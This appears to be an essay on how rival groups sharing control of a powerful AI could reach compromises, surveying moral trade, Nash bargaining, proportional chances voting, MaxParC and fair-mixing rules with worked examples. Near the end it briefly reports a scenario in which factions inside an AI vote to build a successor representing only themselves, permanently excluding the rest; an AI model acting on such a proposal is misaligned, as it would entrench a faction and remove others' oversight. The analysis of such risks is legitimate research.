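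People who disagree completely about one issue can still gain from compromise if they agree about something else. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two colleagues, Rebecca, who plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher, who plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They realise that their donations would roughly cancel out, so they give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. Tossing a coin to decide which campaign gets all the money would not help, because the average effect on the bill would still be roughly zero.

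The trade works even if each person somewhat overrates their own side. Suppose each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other campaign does. Giving $1,000 to each side is then worth as much to Rebecca as giving $500 to hers alone, so she should take the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her campaign.

Such trades are still rare. Ord reports that a website called Repledge planned to cancel out opposing political donations before the 2012 US presidential election and send the money to charity. It closed before any trades were made, presumably because of unresolved legal questions about political donations. Earlier sites had more success with votes. In 2000 and 2004, thousands of Americans offered to swap votes with people in other states. A minor candidate's supporter in a closely contested state would vote for a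 major candidate, and in return someone in a safe state would vote for the minor one.

### When one side has better odds

A compromise worth the same to both sides may not satisfy a party that is likely to win the draw. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example that fits the two groups well, in which each side values its own ideal at 1, the other side's ideal at 0, and a middle policy at 0.7.

If the ecologists have probability p of winning a draw between the two ideals, the draw is worth p to them and 1 − p to the welfarists. The ecologists prefer the middle policy to the draw if p is below 0.7, and the welfarists prefer it if p is above 0.3. Both sides therefore prefer the middle policy when p is between 0.3 and 0.7.

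If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning the draw, they would turn the middle policy down, because 0.7 is less than the 0.8 they expect from the draw. But the two sides could instead agree to a one-third chance of the ecologists' ideal and a two-thirds chance of the middle policy.

| Arrangement | Value to the ecologists | Value to the welfarists |
|---|---|---|
| Draw at 80–20 odds | 0.80 | 0.20 |
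| Middle policy for certain | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One-third ecologists' ideal, two-thirds middle policy | 0.80 | 0.47 |

The mixture leaves the ecologists no worse off and more than doubles the value to the welfarists, whose risk of getting nothing falls from 80 to 33 per cent. The welfarists could give the ecologists a reason to sign by raising the chance of the ecologists' ideal to 40 per cent. The mixture would then be worth 0.82 to the ecologists and 0.42 to the welfarists.

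The same method works for any odds above 70 per cent. If the mixture keeps the ecologists exactly as well off as in the draw, the welfarists get seven thirds of what the draw would give them. At 97 per cent odds, they get 0.07 instead of 0.03. The proportional improvement stays the same as the odds rise, but the amount both sides can gain becomes very small, much as it does between the two great powers when the winner is almost certain.

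In other cases, there may be no middle policy, but a payment can take its place. Ord describes two people who could achieve more by working together on one of their projects than by working separately, though each would slightly rather work alone than join the other's project. Tossing a coin to choose the project could be better for both than working apart. But it would usually be better still to settle on one project and have its owner redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. If the opportunity came up every week, they could also take turns.

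### Several decisions at once

Drawing lots separately for each decision can miss trades across decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who is equally confident in two moral theories and has two unrelated choices to make. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can spend $1 million on helping local homeless people or on reducing the risk of human extinction.

A utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one person to save two, but gives much more weight to reducing extinction risk. A common-sense theory slightly favours helping the homeless over reducing extinction risk, but gives much more weight to not killing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt score each combination of choices on both theories, with the utilitarian score first.

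| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| **Reduce extinction risk** | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
| **Help homeless people** | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny tosses a fair coin for each decision, her expected score is 0 on both theories, and she has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and giving the money to the homeless, which is close to the worst possible result on both. Tossing a single coin to decide which theory controls both decisions avoids that combination, but her expected score on each theory is still 0. If she reduces extinction risk and lets the two people die, she follows each theory on the decision that matters most under it, and she is certain to score 9 on both.

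Two groups sharing an AI would lose out in the same way if they drew lots issue by issue. Over a hundred pairs of decisions like Jenny's, separate coin tosses would fairly reliably give each group an average score close to 0, when both could have had 9. Saunders and others argue that luck tends to even out over many draws. That reduces the risk that one side gets nothing, but the groups would still need to negotiate to make trades that benefit both.

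Politicians often make trades like this. Ord gives the example of an independent senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the one policy she cares about most.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out a drawback of bargaining, which is that settling each question separately may produce a very different result from settling everything together. Nobody can negotiate about everything at once, so somebody has to choose which decisions to package together. The parties may fight over this choice too, since a group gains most when its strongest concerns are packaged with matters on which it is willing to give way.

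### Why parties hide how much they would accept

So far, each party has known what a compromise is worth to the others. Real rivals know only their own values and have reasons to misstate them. Ord describes a vegetarian, Victoria, who agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if her friend Paul stops eating meat. She has to trust that Paul wasn't about to give up meat anyway. Ord calls this counterfactual trust and thinks contract law can't help secure it, because no court can establish what Paul would otherwise have done.

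Börgers and Postl (2009), in *Efficient compromising*, study a simple version of the problem, in which a couple chooses a restaurant. One partner prefers Italian to English and English to Chinese. The other has the opposite ranking. Both know these rankings, and each values their favourite at 100 and their last choice at 0. Neither knows how much the other values the compromise, the English restaurant. They can't pay each other, since couples rarely settle such things with money.

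If both partners count equally, choosing either one's favourite always gives a total value of 100. An efficient rule therefore picks the English restaurant when their values for it total more than 100, and one of the favourites when the total is less.

The obvious way to do this is to ask both partners how much they value the English restaurant, choose it if the total is above 100, and otherwise toss a coin between their favourites. Suppose one partner answers honestly and is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. If the other values the restaurant at 60, an honest answer gives an expected value of 56, while claiming 100 makes the restaurant certain and gives 60. If the other values it at 40, an honest answer gives 46, while claiming 0 guarantees the coin toss and gives 50. The second partner therefore does best by exaggerating, claiming 100 if they like the restaurant even slightly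 more than the coin toss and 0 if they like it slightly less.

Börgers and Postl point out that the chance of getting one's favourite can take the place of money. Someone who reports a higher value for the compromise should get it more often, but should give up some of the chance of their favourite in return. If the extra chance came only from their least favourite restaurant, everyone would exaggerate how much they value the compromise.

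One set of offers would make honest reporting each partner's best choice. If the first partner reports 30, the second can choose between the English restaurant and a 70 per cent chance of their own favourite. The second will choose the English restaurant only if it is worth more than 70 to them, which is when the two values add up to more than 100. The first partner gets the same kind of offer, based on the second's report.

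But the rule sometimes requires chances that add up to more than 100 per cent. If both partners report 30, neither wants the English restaurant, and each must get a 70 per cent chance of their favourite, which makes 140 per cent in total. Börgers and Postl prove that every rule that is always efficient and rewards honesty has this problem, because the chances it requires add up, on average, to more than 100 per cent. The proof is even simpler if one partner counts for more than the other. An efficient rule would then never choose the less important partner's favourite, so that partner would have no chance of it to give up in return for a compromise.

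This result goes further than Hylland's theorem, which covers rules that make honesty the best policy whatever the other voters do. Börgers and Postl require only that honesty be the best policy on average, given how likely each of the other partner's possible values is, and they show that even then no rule can produce a perfectly efficient compromise.

But a slightly imperfect rule can come very close to the efficient one. Börgers and Postl used a computer to find the best rule that keeps both partners honest, allowing each of them 80 possible values for the compromise. When the partners count equally and all values are equally likely, this rule is almost identical to the efficient one. The main difference is that it rules out the compromise if either partner values it at less than about 8, even if the other values it highly. The average loss of welfare is about 0.015 per cent, compared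 with about 14 per cent for tossing a coin every time without asking anyone about the compromise.

Börgers and Postl tried 100 assumptions about how likely each value is, and the loss was always below 0.025 per cent when the partners counted equally. When one partner counted for more, the loss reached about 5 per cent in the worst case.

These results suggest that private information is a much smaller obstacle than the impossibility proof implies, at least between two parties of equal standing. But the task is easier in the model than it would be for rivals over a powerful AI, because there are only three options, each side knows how the other ranks them, and the rule's designer knows how likely each value is. The best rule also needs a table of probabilities for choosing between the two favourites when it rejects the compromise. Börgers and Postl could find no clear pattern in that table,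 so rivals would have to accept odds that nobody could easily explain to them.

### Offers and counter-offers

Echenique and Núñez instead propose a procedure called the multimatum, which an arbitrator can run without knowing what either side wants. They put both parties on a common scale, where a policy's score for a party is the fraction of policies that the party likes no better than it. They aim for the policy that makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible. Under fairly mild conditions, each party scores at least one half.

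The multimatum has up to four steps:

1. One party offers a set of policies.
2. The other party either picks a policy from the set, which ends the process, or rejects the whole set.
3. A party that rejects the offer must make a counter-offer at least as large as the original set.
4. The first party must then pick a policy from the counter-offer.

The size rule discourages either side from making a very narrow offer. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists must decide what fraction of the land to leave wild. The ecologists want all of it left wild and the welfarists want none. If the ecologists offer only fractions between 80 and 100 per cent, the welfarists can reject this and reply with an equally narrow range, from 0 to 20 per cent. The ecologists would then have to settle for 20 per cent.

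If the ecologists begin with the range from 0 to 100 per cent, the welfarists will choose 0. The ecologists do best by offering everything from 50 to 100 per cent. The welfarists will then choose 50, because any counter-offer of the same size would let the ecologists choose at least 50. Echenique and Núñez prove that if both parties look ahead and act in their own interest at every step, the result is always the kind of compromise they are aiming for.

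The arbitrator doesn't need to know the two parties' preferences, but the parties need to know each other's. The ecologists can't make the best offer unless they can predict how the welfarists will respond, so a moderate group can gain by appearing extreme. Suppose the welfarists secretly think that leaving half the land wild would be ideal, and dislike any move from half in either direction. On the common scale, the right compromise would leave two thirds of the land wild, which gives each side a score of two thirds. But if the ecologists believe that the welfarists want no wild land, they will offer the range from 50 to 100 per cent, and the welfarists will get their ideal of 50 per cent.

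The multimatum differs from Börgers and Postl's rule in what it assumes people know. In the restaurant problem, the partners and the designer all know the rankings and the odds, but each partner's value for the compromise is private. In the multimatum, the arbitrator needs to know none of this, but the parties need to know each other's preferences in full. Neither method covers rivals who are unsure even what the other side wants most.

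Someone also has to decide how to measure the size of a set of policies. The example counts every percentage point of land equally, but another measure could give more weight to differences near the top of the range. Echenique and Núñez show that a suitable choice of measure can make almost any efficient policy the compromise, as long as neither party gets its ideal. If the ecologists choose the measure, they can make the procedure favour them before the first offer. The two parties may find it easier to agree on a measure before they know which policies are on the table, but in a dispute over AI they will often have a good idea of the policies from the start.

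Echenique and Núñez's procedure works for only two parties, and they expect that extending it to more would be difficult. It also gives neither side a way to walk out and doesn't take into account that one side may be in a stronger position, so a group with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race for control might refuse to take part. Echenique and Núñez suggest letting either party choose an outside option instead of the other's offer, but they leave its effects to future research.

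## Using a lottery to make the parties negotiate

Echenique and Núñez leave open what happens when a party would rather walk away than accept an offer. The fallback can be a lottery with fixed odds. The lottery is then useful mainly as a threat that gets the parties to negotiate, and if they reach a deal, it isn't held.

### Proportional chances voting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the imaginary parliament of moral theories in 2006. He developed the idea with Ord, and Newberry and Ord later proposed specific rules for it:

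1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In a parliament of 100, one percentage point of credence buys one delegate.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. A draw decides the winner, and each option's chance equals its share of the votes.

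In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and she gives some credence to each of four moral views.

| View | Delegates | Dishes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40 | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30 | Linguine |
| Animal Welfare | 10 | Curry |
| No Pork | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed the view she finds most likely, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which she thinks has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible. If the delegates voted without negotiating and then drew lots, she would have a 40 per cent chance of eating pork, which the other 60 delegates strongly oppose.

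Newberry and Ord expect negotiation to lead to the curry. The Animal Welfare delegates would try to talk others out of the linguine, everyone outside Human Welfare would try to talk others out of the pork pie, and nobody objects strongly to the curry.

But the threat of a draw can't produce this result by itself. The 40 Human Welfare delegates rank the curry last of the three dishes because Kira would enjoy it least. In a one-off vote, they would do better to keep their 40 per cent chance of pork pie, even if they care little about dinner. They have a reason to give way only if the others offer something in return, such as votes on a question that matters more for human welfare. Newberry and Ord allow for such trades when the parliament considers several decisions together.

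The lottery gives even a majority a reason to bargain. Suppose the ecologists have 60 delegates, the welfarists have 40, and a compromise is worth 70 to each side. Under plurality voting, the ecologists could ignore the welfarists and get 100. The lottery gives them only a 60% chance of that, which is worth 60, so they gain 10 by compromising and the welfarists gain 30. With 90 delegates, the ecologists would accept only a deal worth more than 90. But the ten opposing votes would still lower their expected score by 10 points, so they would have some reason to listen to proposals.

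### Pretending that there will be a draw

Newberry and Ord don't want Kira to risk the pork pie, so the draw in their parliament is only a pretence and the option with the most votes wins. If the 60 delegates who oppose pork agree on the curry, the pork pie loses by 60 to 40, whereas in a real draw it would win two times in five. In a summary of this trick reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a LessWrong forum discussion, Bostrom says the imagined draw removes the artificial 50 per cent threshold that would otherwise give a majority bloc absolute power.

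The trick works only if the majority doesn't know that the most popular option will win. If the 60 ecologists knew, they would vote for their own ideal and get 100 instead of 70, and the welfarists would have nothing to offer them. Even if nobody leaked the secret, the results would reveal it. A side with 60 per cent of the votes would win every time, whereas a real lottery would give it ten wins in a row only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

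Newberry and Ord can stipulate that their imaginary delegates never notice the deception. Anyone who tried this on real principals would have to deceive all of them, including the majority, which has the most to gain from finding out. Rivals who want the incentive to compromise must therefore accept a real risk that the draw will take place.

The final plurality vote also brings back cycles, a familiar problem with majority decisions. Suppose Kira divides her credence equally among three theories that rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In separate votes between two options, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect. Putting more decisions into one vote reduces the problem, but a single vote on everything Kira will ever do would be too complicated to guide her.

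### Why promises are not enough

If the lottery is actually held, proportional chances voting looks like random dictatorship with a discussion beforehand. Newberry and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the arithmetic is much the same, but they argue that "dictator" is the wrong word because the drawn ballot may be a vote for a compromise.

This reply assumes that delegates keep their promises. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists have 50 votes each and agree to vote for a compromise worth 60 to each. The table shows their expected payoffs if they keep or break the agreement, with the ecologists' payoff first.

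| | Welfarists vote for the compromise | Welfarists vote for their ideal |
|---|---|---|
| **Ecologists vote for the compromise** | 60, 60 | 30, 80 |
| **Ecologists vote for their ideal** | 80, 30 | 50, 50 |

The ecologists and the welfarists each gain 20 by breaking their promise, whatever the other side does. If both sides see this, they end up with the draw. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it follows from the property that makes a random ballot strategyproof. Since naming your favourite is always your best vote, you always have a reason to break an agreement to name something else.

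So the objection is correct about non-binding talk. Discussion before a secret random ballot should change nothing if the parties care only about the result. The threat of a draw is useful only if the parties have open votes, an enforceable contract, or a voting rule that makes each side's support for the compromise conditional on the other's.

### The draw as a fallback

Bargaining theory is the study of which agreement parties would reach if agreements were binding. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the random dictator point as one possible disagreement point. It gives each party the value it would expect from a lottery over control, with odds equal to the parties' weights. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists each value their own ideal at 1 and the other group's at 0. If the ecologists have a weight of 0.8, the random dictator point is 0.8 for them and 0.2 for the welfarists.

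Write uᵢ for what an agreement is worth to party i, dᵢ for what its fallback is worth, and pᵢ for its weight. The weighted Nash solution is the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

A larger exponent gives a party more influence. Splitting a party in two makes no difference, because x^0.3 × x^0.1 equals x^0.4.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1 covers two parties with two opposed options, when the fallback gives each party its worst result. Let λ be the chance of the ecologists' ideal, which makes an agreement worth λ to them and 1 − λ to the welfarists. If the ecologists' weight is p, the product is λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p). Its logarithm is p ln λ + (1 − p) ln(1 − λ), which has this slope:

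p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ)

The slope is positive when λ is below p, zero when they are equal, and negative when λ is above p, so the product is largest when λ = p. This is the random dictatorship lottery again. Threatening the parties with that lottery can't improve on a bargain that already leads to it.

A good third option, such as the earlier middle policy worth 0.7 to each side, gives the parties something to gain by negotiating. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the Nash solution mixes the middle policy with the ecologists' ideal, in proportions that depend on the fallback.

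| Fallback | Exponents | Chance of middle policy | Value to ecologists | Value to welfarists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's worst result | 0.8 and 0.2 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| The 80–20 draw | 0.8 and 0.2 | 36% | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| The 80–20 draw | Equal | 48% | 0.86 | 0.33 |

If the fallback is each side's worst result, the ecologists get only what the draw would have given them, and the welfarists take the whole gain. Both sides gain if the fallback is the draw, but the ecologists' weight then counts twice, in the odds and in the exponents. Two groups that agree on the draw as the fallback can therefore still disagree about how to divide the gains. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that two parties bargaining from a weighted draw should have equal exponents to avoid this double counting, but later withdrew the argument. A parliament multiplies the gains of all its delegates,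 so a theory with four times as many delegates gets four times the exponent.

Nobody can shift the draw by adding terrible options to the list, which is an advantage of using it as a fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, a grant-maker with four applications who is torn between a theory that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count |
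|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine experiments on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives the theories equal weight and uses the worst available result on each as the fallback. Without the rat experiments, the formula picks disease eradication. Adding them lowers the fallback for the theory that counts animals, and the formula switches to cash transfers, even though neither theory would recommend the experiments. A lottery between the options each theory ranks first stays the same, because neither ranks the experiments first. Ignoring options that are worse than some alternative on both theories would also prevent the switch.

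Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still tentatively prefer that a person under moral uncertainty maximise expected choiceworthiness. This means scoring each option on every theory, weighting each score by the person's credence in that theory, and choosing the option with the highest total. One reason is that the Nash formula is indifferent between splitting a budget and flipping a suitable coin for all of it, which few people who want to split it would accept. The other is that the Nash solution can change when somebody packages the same decisions differently, as in Jenny's case.

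They think the most plausible defence of bargaining concerns fanaticism. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, so someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness might have to devote her life to them even if she is almost certain that they can't suffer. Bargaining usually gives an unlikely theory much less influence, but it can give one too much if the fallback is terrible for the stronger party. Suppose the welfarists have a weight of only 1 per cent, and a failure to agree is worth −99 to the ecologists and 0 to the welfarists. If the two ideals are the only options, the Nash solution gives the welfarists theirs for certain. If the fallback were a weighted draw instead, they would get a 1 per cent chance of it.

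Maximising expected choiceworthiness is harder to recommend to rival groups, because it requires them to score options honestly on a common scale. Newberry and Ord compare it to range voting, in which voters score every option and the highest total wins. Their comparison assumes that nobody votes strategically, but real groups would.

### Building the bargain into the ballot

Under range voting, a faction with 55 of 100 votes can always win by scoring its favourite at 100 and everything else at 0. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) describes two methods that deny majorities this power and still reward compromise.

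The Nash Lottery does the bargaining automatically. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and a computer finds the winning probabilities that maximize the product of the voters' expected ratings. This is the Nash solution with a fallback of 0 for everyone and an equal exponent for each voter. Maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the expected ratings. Heitzig and colleagues prove that replacing the logarithm with any other function would destroy the proportional distribution of power.

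The method has drawbacks. Nobody can do the calculation by hand, and raising one option's rating can increase another option's chances.

Their other method, Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), uses conditional approval. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100. A voter who rates an option 30 approves it if less than 30 per cent of all voters do not approve it. A rating of 0 means the voter never approves the option, and 100 means the voter always does. Once the approvals are settled, an official draws one ballot at random. The winner is the option with the most approvals overall among those the voter who cast that ballot approves.

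Suppose five voters rate a deal at 0, 10, 30, 50 and 90. To count the votes, the official puts the ratings in ascending order and looks for the first one higher than the percentage of voters who come before it.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who come before | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Original ratings | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Ratings after voter 2 changes | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 90 |

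With the original ratings, only voter 5 approves the deal. If voter 2's rating rises from 10 to 30, it exceeds 20, so voters 2 to 5 all approve, and one person's change of mind has raised the number of approvals from one to four. Heitzig and colleagues took this idea from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who studied how people join a collective action once enough others have joined.

Conditional approval also solves the problem of broken promises. Suppose there are 55 ecologists, 25 welfarists and 20 developers. Each group values its own ideal at 100, the other groups' ideals at 0, and a deal among all three at 70. With ordinary approval, the welfarists can withdraw their support and still benefit from everyone else's.

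| What happens | Result | Ecologists | Welfarists | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves the deal | Draw between the three ideals | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Everybody approves it | Deal for certain | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Welfarists withdraw, ordinary approval | 75% deal, 25% welfarists' ideal | 52.5 | 77.5 | 52.5 |
| Welfarists withdraw, conditional approval | Draw between the three ideals | 55 | 25 | 20 |

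Under ordinary approval, the welfarists can raise their payoff from 70 to 77.5 by withdrawing, but this leaves the ecologists worse off than in the draw, so the ecologists would withdraw too. Under MaxParC, everyone can rate the deal at 1, meaning they approve it only if nobody refuses. If the welfarists then withdraw, everyone else's approval lapses and the welfarists' payoff falls to 25.

Even if the developers reject every deal, the other two groups can cooperate. Suppose they find a policy worth 80 to each of them and nothing to the developers. They rate it at 21, just above the 20 per cent of voters who will refuse. It then has an 80 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 64 to each of the two groups. The developers keep their 20 per cent chance, so the ecologists can't use their majority to shut them out.

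Heitzig and colleagues prove that in cases like these no group or alliance can gain by changing its ratings once everyone supports the deal. An agreement would therefore be stable, but the groups might not reach it. If everyone else rates the deal at 0, a group gains nothing by rating it higher, so the groups still have to talk to each other before they vote.

### Testing the methods in simulations

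Heitzig and colleagues tested ten voting methods on almost 3 million computer-generated decisions, varying the number of options, the size of the group and the voters' attitudes to risk. In some versions, voters had random preferences. In others, they formed blocs with similar tastes, or had positions in a policy space and preferred options close to their position. The voters saw opinion polls, voted, and could then revise their ballots. Some voted sincerely and others strategically, alone or in coordinated groups.

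| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | About 67% |
| Nash Lottery and MaxParC | About 61% |
| Random ballot | About 57% |

By this measure, a plain random ballot does ten percentage points worse than plurality voting, and replacing it with either new method recovers about four of those points.

MaxParC produced a certain winner in about 19 per cent of the decisions and the Nash Lottery in about 11 per cent; the rest were still left to chance. The most likely option had an average chance of 69 per cent under MaxParC and 56 per cent under the Nash Lottery. The simulated voters could not invent new options, which is one of the main things Newberry and Ord expect delegates to do, so real negotiators might find a deal more often.

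The welfare cost depends on how voters' preferences are distributed and on how much weight the measure gives to the worst-off voters. Majority methods did well when most voters found a central option acceptable and so preferred it to a lottery. When preferences had no pattern or voters formed separate blocs, majority methods produced slightly more total welfare, but the two new methods and the other proportional lotteries did better for the worst-off.

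Heitzig and colleagues also found that in more than 75 per cent of decisions, the welfare gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the average welfare lost by switching to MaxParC. They conclude that the welfare lost to fairness is small compared with the inequality that majority rule produces. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap MaxParC would close, and it counts each voter's expected result before the draw, so somebody may still lose badly after it.

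### When the threat of a draw fails

Two other methods in the simulations used a random ballot unless every voter supported the same compromise. Average voter satisfaction under these methods was no higher than under a plain random ballot. When a compromise must be unanimous, any one party can force the draw by refusing, and a refusal becomes more likely as the number of parties grows.

MaxParC can tolerate a few hold-outs, but only by letting them benefit from the deal. If 100 voters rate a deal worth 70 at 1, it fails if one person refuses. If they rate it at 2, it survives one refusal, and the person who refuses gets a 99 per cent chance of the deal and a 1 per cent chance of their own ideal, for an expected value of 70.3. Everyone would therefore like to be the one who refuses, but the deal fails if two people do.

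When there are more parties, some can also do better by leaving others out. Suppose three groups of equal size each value a deal among all three at 55, compared with the 33 they expect from the draw. Any two of them can instead agree on a deal that, if they win the draw, is worth 90 to each of them and nothing to the third. Their combined chance of winning is two-thirds, so this deal is worth 60 to each partner, which gives any two groups a reason to abandon the deal among all three. The excluded group can then offer one of the partners better terms, and the alliances may never settle down.

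Börgers and Postl found that hidden preferences cause trouble even between two parties. Suppose two equal groups use the Nash Lottery, and a compromise is really worth 70 to each. If both are honest, they get it for certain. If the ecologists rate it at only 40, the lottery gives it a five-in-six chance and the ecologists' ideal a one-in-six chance. The lie raises the ecologists' payoff to 75 and lowers the welfarists' to about 58. If both groups rate the compromise at 40, they get a coin toss between their ideals, worth 50 to each. Under MaxParC, secret preferences can lead supporters to misjudge how many voters will refuse a deal. If they expect 20 per cent to refuse, they will rate the deal at 21, and it fails if 22 per cent refuse.

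Bargaining also brings back the threats that a simple draw avoids. A group with 10 of 100 votes could demand concessions by threatening to vote for something that everyone else values at −1,000, which would lower the expected value for each of them by 100 points. The draw gives majorities a reason to make concessions to small groups, including those that make such threats. Bostrom wants to stipulate that the imaginary delegates don't engage in blackmail, but he admits that he hasn't fully specified what this would rule out.

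Another participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* reports a problem that two workshops failed to solve. Suppose an AI acts on the votes of several value systems and is about to build a more powerful successor. Some of them could propose a successor that represents only them. If the proposal passes, the others lose their votes for good. If a random draw decides the outcome, a coalition with 60 per cent of the votes can't be sure of passing the proposal, but it still has a 60 per cent chance. The value systems could all agree in advance never to vote for such proposals, but one that expected to get the first chance to exclude its rivals might refuse.

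Finally, a group with sufficiently convex returns doesn't fear the draw, and it may turn down every compromise the others can afford to offer.

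## Dividing resources, taking turns and drawing lots

In proportional chances voting, the parties face a lottery if their talks fail. The fallback could instead be to divide the resources, with each party using its share as it likes. A group with 40 per cent of the claims would then be sure to get 40 per cent of the resources, rather than a 40 per cent chance of everything.

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives the example of a banker who donates most of her earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a moral theory on which global health charities come first, and 40 per cent in one on which fighting climate change for future generations matters more. Lloyd thinks she should give 60 per cent of the money to health and 40 per cent to climate. A health group with 60 per cent of the claims on an AI and a climate group with 40 per cent could face the same question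 if the AI can do a fixed amount of research each year.

### Three meanings of 60–40

The two groups could give their claims proportional weight in three ways:

- **Split:** every year, 60 per cent of the AI's capacity goes to health research and 40 per cent to climate research.
- **Rota:** in every ten years, the health group directs the whole AI for six years and the climate group for four.
- **Lottery:** one draw gives the health group a 60 per cent chance of directing the AI permanently and the climate group a 40 per cent chance.

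Social choice theorists often represent dividing resources, taking turns and drawing lots in the same way, as a list of weights that add up to 1. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) call such a list a mixture. Their examples include a city that divides its budget between a library and a concert hall, a club that schedules weekly meetings, and a public TV station that divides its broadcasting time between languages. They think choosing a single outcome in such cases is unfair on its face, because everyone should get some of what they want.

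But they have frequent, low-stakes decisions in mind. For rare, high-stakes decisions, they say, voters usually want one definite outcome, and randomising is only second best. Deciding who controls a powerful AI is a rare, high-stakes decision, although deciding how to use its capacity from week to week is much more like scheduling a club.

### Fair shares and honest votes

In Aziz and colleagues' model, each voter either likes or dislikes each option, and their utility is the total weight of the options they like. If the health group's 60 members like only health research, a mixture with 60 per cent health research gives each of them a utility of 0.6. The calculation is the same for a budget, a rota or a lottery.

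Ideally, a rule for choosing the mixture should be strategyproof. It should also be efficient, so that no other mixture is better for some voters and worse for none, and it should give each of n voters a fair share, a utility of at least 1/n. A stronger version of fair share requires that each member of a group with identical preferences get a utility of at least the group's share of the electorate.

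Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Richard Stong proved in 2005 that no rule can always meet all three, even with the weaker version of fair share. Brandt, Brandl, Peters and Stricker proved a stronger theorem in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences*. With at least four options and six voters, the three requirements still conflict even if fairness requires only that every voter like at least one option whose weight is above zero.

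Each of the best-known rules therefore gives something up. The utilitarian rule puts all the weight on the most popular option. The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest utility, then the next lowest, and so on. The conditional utilitarian rule gives each voter an equal share of the weight and puts that share on the most popular option the voter likes. The Nash rule, like the Nash Lottery, maximises the product of the voters' utilities.

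| Rule | Health–climate split | Fair share for groups | Always efficient | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 100–0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Egalitarian | 50–50 | No | Yes | No |
| Conditional utilitarian | 60–40 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash | 60–40 | Yes | Yes | No |

The egalitarian rule splits the AI equally because it treats any number of people with identical preferences as one person. People can also gain under this rule by lying about their preferences. Suppose Ann likes A and B, Bob likes only B, and Carol likes only C. If all three are honest, B and C each get half the weight, and Ann's utility is 0.5. If Ann claims to like only A, each option gets a third. Ann still likes B, so her utility rises to two thirds.

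Aziz and colleagues prove that people gain nothing from such lies if the organisers can exclude them from whatever they claimed to dislike. A gym can turn Ann away from class B. But the climate group's opponents will live in the same climate as everyone else, so this remedy does not work for most of what a powerful AI might do.

The conditional utilitarian rule can waste some of the weight. In an example adapted from Aziz and colleagues, five voters choose among four projects.

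| Voter | Projects the voter likes |
|---|---|
| 1 | D |
| 2 | C and D |
| 3 | A and B |
| 4 | A and C |
| 5 | B and D |

Voters 1, 2 and 5 put their slices on D, the most popular project. Voter 3 splits a slice between A and B, and voter 4 splits one between A and C. A therefore gets 20 per cent, B and C get 10 each, and D gets 60. If A got 30 per cent and D got 70 instead, voter 1's utility would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 and nobody else's would change.

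In specially constructed cases with a million voters, another mixture could make everyone about 33 times better off than the conditional utilitarian rule does. But in Aziz and colleagues' simulations with few voters, the waste was consistently small. The rule also compares well with drawing an order of voters, the usual way to handle ties under random dictatorship. In one case with six voters, everyone has a utility of 0.5 under the rule and 0.44 under the drawn order.

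This conflict doesn't arise while the two groups have only two options. The conditional utilitarian rule is always efficient when there are at most three options or at most four voters, so in those cases it meets all three conditions. The conditions start to conflict when the groups have more projects to choose from and their tastes overlap, which is also when they have the most to gain from a deal.

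### Why a share, a turn and a chance have different values

The formula treats a voter's utility as proportional to the weight of what they like. If that is wrong, the split, the rota and the lottery can have very different values. The table below gives examples, showing each group's result as a percentage of what it would get from ten years of full control. The health group's figure comes first.

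| How value depends on research | Split | Rota | Lottery, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the amount | 60, 40 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Square root of each year's amount | 77, 63 | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| Square root of the ten-year total | 77, 63 | 77, 63 | 60, 40 |
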